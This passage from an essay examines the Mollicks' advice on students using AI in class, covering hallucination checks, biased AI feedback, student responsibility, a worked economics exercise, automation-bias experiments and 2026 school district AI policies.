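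But rare errors make the Mollicks' advice harder to follow. With that better model, a student would have to check about 100 answers to find one mistake, and a teacher doing five trial runs would usually find none. Telling students what to look up every time then makes more sense than telling them to question everything. What they look up should include citations, figures that an argument depends on, and definitions that later lessons will build on.

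### Bias

Fact-checking won't necessarily reveal bias, because a biased answer may contain no false statements. Mollick and Mollick, who trace bias to training data and later human tuning, warned in 2024 that it can be "especially pernicious" because it seems to come from an objective machine. Students who would question a teacher's favouritism may not think to question bias in a computer's answer.

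AI feedback on student work may be biased. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 empirical studies of LLMs in education, cites research in which prompts containing male names drew more confident or positive assessments than equivalent prompts containing female names. It also cites evidence that giving a model a role can sometimes increase stereotyping, which matters for the Mollicks' exercises because their prompts give the AI a role.

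The Mollicks ask students to report any bias they notice. After a simulation, for instance, the teacher can ask whether they detected bias in the scenario or the interaction. The question makes sense when the bias is visible, such as when every investor in a simulation is a man and every assistant is a woman. It is much less useful for feedback, because a student who gets lukewarm comments on an essay can't see what the AI would have written to someone with a different name.

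The difference may show only across many outputs. Suppose an AI marks essays out of 100 and gives women 1 point less on average, while its marks for the same essay typically vary by about 5 points from one attempt to the next. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap by the usual statistical standard, a teacher would need to submit the essay about 400 times under a woman's name and 400 times under a man's. If 30 students each submitted it once under each name, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 3.6 points or more. A school or the company that sells the tool could run the larger test, but an individual student could not.

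Students can at least leave their names off work they give to an AI, which also protects their privacy. This removes only one cue, because Delikoura and colleagues report that models also associate dialects and other identity markers with particular traits.

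## Making students responsible for AI-assisted work

If a chatbot invents a citation and a student hands it in, the Mollicks hold the student responsible. In 2023, they told students to remain the "human in the loop", meaning someone who supervises an automated system and can overrule it. A student does this by deciding what to ask the AI, judging its answers, rejecting poor ones and adding ideas of their own. The Mollicks want students to hold themselves to a higher standard than handing in AI output that seems "good enough".

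In 2024, Mollick and Mollick also suggested having students examine how much they, rather than the AI, were steering the conversation. Fact-checking can't show this, because a student could correct every error in an essay whose whole argument came from the AI.

The advice is to hold students responsible for errors in their work, including errors an AI made, and a teacher can adopt this rule by writing it into the syllabus. The advice also includes a prediction that students who know they are responsible will check their work more. This could be wrong, since students have always been responsible for their spelling and many still don't proofread. Tech Policy Press describes a similar problem in public administration, where a person may be formally responsible but still rely too heavily on a machine.

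### What the Mollicks ask students to do

Before they start, students get written guidelines warning that the AI can fool them, that it doesn't know them or their situation, and that they are responsible for their own work. The Mollicks also suggest that the teacher use the prompt in front of the class, check the AI's facts and argue with its feedback, asking at each step whether the advice makes sense and whether to act on it. This demonstration probably helps more than the guidelines, because students can see what checking involves.

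Students then do the exercise and hand in the whole conversation with a paragraph of reflection. For example, if the AI gave feedback on a draft, they explain whether and how they will use that feedback. The class can discuss these reflections to review the topic and compare ways of working with the AI.

Students also add an appendix to any assignment, stating what they used the AI for and where its output fits into their work. The Mollicks rightly say that citing the AI is not enough. From a citation alone, a teacher can't tell whether ChatGPT corrected the punctuation or supplied the argument.

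Teachers should let students opt out of AI assignments, though the Mollicks don't say what those students should do instead. The alternative needs to teach the same thing and take about as much effort, so that opting out is neither a punishment nor a way to get less homework.

Handing in whole conversations also creates a privacy problem that the Mollicks overlook. A student may tell a chatbot something they would not tell a teacher. An honest answer to the AI coach might name the teammate who did no work, but a student who knows the teacher will read it may answer less candidly. Teachers could let students remove personal passages before handing in the conversation.

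### One assignment from start to finish

An economics class could use the Mollicks' "AI as student" exercise just after studying opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up by making a choice. The teacher first demonstrates the exercise with a different concept, picking out a doubtful sentence in the AI's answer and checking it against the textbook.

At home, a student pastes in the prompt. The AI introduces itself, asks what it should explain and how, and then writes a one-paragraph explanation and two short stories. In the first story, Maya goes to a free concert on an evening when she could have worked a shift for $60 or tutored for $45. The AI puts her opportunity cost at $105. In the second, Leo turns down a $30,000 job to spend a year at university, and the AI counts the lost salary as part of the year's cost.

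When the AI asks how well it did, the student replies that Maya's cost is $60, because she could have taken the shift or the tutoring but not both. The AI insists that she gave up both. The Mollicks warn that this may happen, and tell students they can end the conversation unless the AI's argument makes them reconsider. The student checks the textbook, finds that only the best alternative counts, and sticks to $60. The student also has to explain that Leo's story is right because he would have earned the salary if he hadn't enrolled.

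The student hands in a one-page explanation of opportunity cost with the conversation, the reflection and the appendix. The appendix might read: "I used ChatGPT for two examples. Maya's is in my second paragraph, where I changed $105 to $60. Leo's is in my third." In the reflection, the student says whether the AI explained and applied the concept correctly, what surprised them, what the exercise revealed about their own knowledge, and which other sources they checked. This student admits that they accepted the $105 until they reread the definition.

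Each student gets different stories, but the teacher notices that several students let the AI add alternatives together. The next lesson therefore begins with Maya's evening. Students who opted out can join the discussion because they have assessed two stories written by the teacher, one of them with the same mistake.

### Falling asleep at the wheel

In their 2024 paper, the Mollicks also warn of a tendency to "fall asleep at the wheel" while working with AI, citing Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School. For his 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates who were good at maths. He could mark their decisions because he had built the applications from data on people who had taken a maths test.

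He randomly gave the recruiters one of three AI systems, or none. One system was always right, another about 85 percent of the time and the third about 75 percent. The systems predicted maths ability and could not hold a conversation. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for their own accuracy.

Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75 percent system spent roughly 9 or 10 seconds longer, while those with the 85 percent system spent no extra time. The better system therefore led to less effort than the worse one.

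The evidence that it also led to worse decisions is weak. Recruiters made the right choice about 75 percent of the time with the weaker system, 74 percent with the better one and 72 percent without AI, and the difference between the two AI groups was far from statistically significant. Recruiters with the weaker system did better only on a score that also factored in their confidence, and that result was borderline significant.

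Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The results don't support the comparison with no AI. Collins also points out that the better system would have scored 85 percent on its own, so recruiters would have done better by always following it. He adds that the recruiters' instructions described the better system more favorably, which may explain some of the difference between the groups.

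These objections are serious for a company that only wants to hire the right people. The finding about time is stronger, and it matters more in a classroom because students need the effort as well as the right answer. The experiment can't show whether a personal stake makes people check, because every group could earn the bonus.

### Do people check when it counts?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments on "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does a specific sum while the person stays in charge of the reasoning. The Mollicks make much the same distinction between outsourcing work and outsourcing thinking.

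The 1,372 participants answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. They didn't know it had instructions to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

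In the first experiment, people without AI got 46 percent of the questions right. People with access to it got 71 percent right when its answer was correct and 32 percent when its answer was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who consulted it accepted its answer about 80 percent of the time. Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong.

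The 80 percent figure probably overstates how often people surrendered. The AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided, so some participants would have written them anyway. The 14-percentage-point fall compared with having no AI is a better measure of the harm.

The third experiment came closest to testing the Mollicks' prediction. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others got neither the rewards nor the feedback. Everyone also answered one question without AI, for comparison.

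| Share of questions answered correctly | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 42% | 64% |
| AI available and correct | 69% | 81% |
| AI available and wrong | 31% | 46% |

Among people who consulted the AI, rewards and feedback raised the share of its wrong answers they rejected from 20 to 42 percent. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers, and they scored about 19 points lower when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI.

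This is encouraging for the Mollicks, but it doesn't show that responsibility alone makes students check. Shaw and Nave always gave rewards and feedback together, so either could have produced the improvement. The feedback also exposed the AI's mistakes within seconds, whereas a student may wait a week to get an essay back. Similarly, students in the lesson on hallucination improved most on the task where they had learned which of their answers were wrong. Teachers could therefore start with short exercises in which students accept or reject an AI's answer and immediately learn whether they were right.

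### Objections to holding students responsible

A student can also get an AI to write the reflection, including a surprise and a lesson learned. The Mollicks' 2023 paper doesn't address this, but the teacher can ask the student in the class discussion why Maya's $105 was wrong. Teachers could also have students write the reflection by hand at the start of the next lesson.

A teacher who reads 250 words a minute needs four hours to read 2,000-word conversations from 30 students, before marking anything. The Mollicks think the reading is worthwhile because teachers can see what students have understood and adjust their lessons. Teachers can get much of this benefit in less time if students highlight the exchange in which they questioned the AI most closely. The teacher can then read those passages and a few complete conversations chosen at random.

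It may also be unfair to blame novices for errors they had little chance of finding, like those in the statistics experiment. A school could reasonably hold students responsible for the checks it has taught them, and make them correct other errors without losing marks. Under that rule, a student who failed to look up a citation would lose marks, but one who believed a subtly wrong explanation after consulting the textbook would not.

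Students may also try to blame the AI. *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) found that people who considered themselves expert in AI blamed it more after a failure. An appendix written before anyone finds the error makes this harder, because the student has already said which parts they took from the AI.

Teachers and AI companies share responsibility with the student. The teacher chose the exercise and could have tested it, and the company decided how its AI presents doubtful answers. The Mollicks give teachers many tasks, but in their 2024 discussion of ethics, they ask AI companies for free access for education.

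Companies could do more. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that deferring to a machine in high-stakes decisions interferes with a person's duty to use their own judgment. They propose design tools that add friction to encourage people to trust the system more critically. A homework assistant could add friction by asking for the student's own answer before giving one.

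### What universities and school districts chose in 2026

Brown University has so far left most of the decision to its teachers. In the *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), published in July, the provost announced policy templates that faculty could adapt for their autumn courses. He also planned a consultation on whether the whole university needs a baseline policy. The Mollicks would probably welcome this freedom, since they think instructors know best what their classes need. But a student taking four courses could face four sets of rules on what to disclose, so a common format for the appendix would be a sensible baseline.

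Other teachers may prefer assignments that make it hard to rely on AI, such as in-class essays or oral exams. These don't depend on students being honest about their AI use, but they also give students no practice in judging an AI's answers. The two approaches work well together. After the exercise on opportunity cost, for example, a five-minute quiz with laptops closed would show which students could work out the cost of a new choice.

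New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools that students use themselves, from its programme for two-year-olds through eighth grade (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total, with exceptions for assistive technology and for students learning English. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

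Up to 50,000 high-school students can take part in pilots under a trained teacher's direct supervision. One of the five tools, Edia, coaches students through maths problems and prompts them to explain their reasoning, for at most 20 minutes a week. In another pilot, students examine AI output for bias and faulty reasoning. All high-school students will also have access to two 45-minute lessons a year on AI, including its risks and biases. The city will review school technology for evidence that it helps students learn and hold vendors accountable for safety and transparency, so students won't be the only ones responsible.

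Los Angeles went further and restricted access for students of all ages for the 2026–27 school year. According to K-12 Dive, students 13 or older could previously use approved AI tools if they had taken a digital citizenship course and reviewed the district's rules on responsible use. The district has therefore suspended a system that, like the Mollicks', relied on preparing students to use AI responsibly. It says the restriction will apply while it reviews safeguards and how AI is used in teaching.

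Both districts will find their policies hard to enforce. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, reports that generative AI is now part of Google Search, translation apps and presentation software. Los Angeles told students not to interact with Google's AI summaries, but they can hardly avoid reading them. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group that urges caution about AI, told Klein that giving up on a ban for this reason was "a lazy argument". She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor, hopes the pause will lead to ideas for safer products, though she would rather schools or communities set their own policies.

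The New York moratorium conflicts less with the Mollicks' proposals than it might seem. Their 2023 tutor prompt asks whether the user is a high school student, a college student or a professional, and has no option for younger children. The Los Angeles restriction covers students the Mollicks had in mind. But Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* describes it as removing access on district-issued devices, so a teenager with a phone can still use a chatbot for homework. Teachers there still need to tell students what they must check and disclose.
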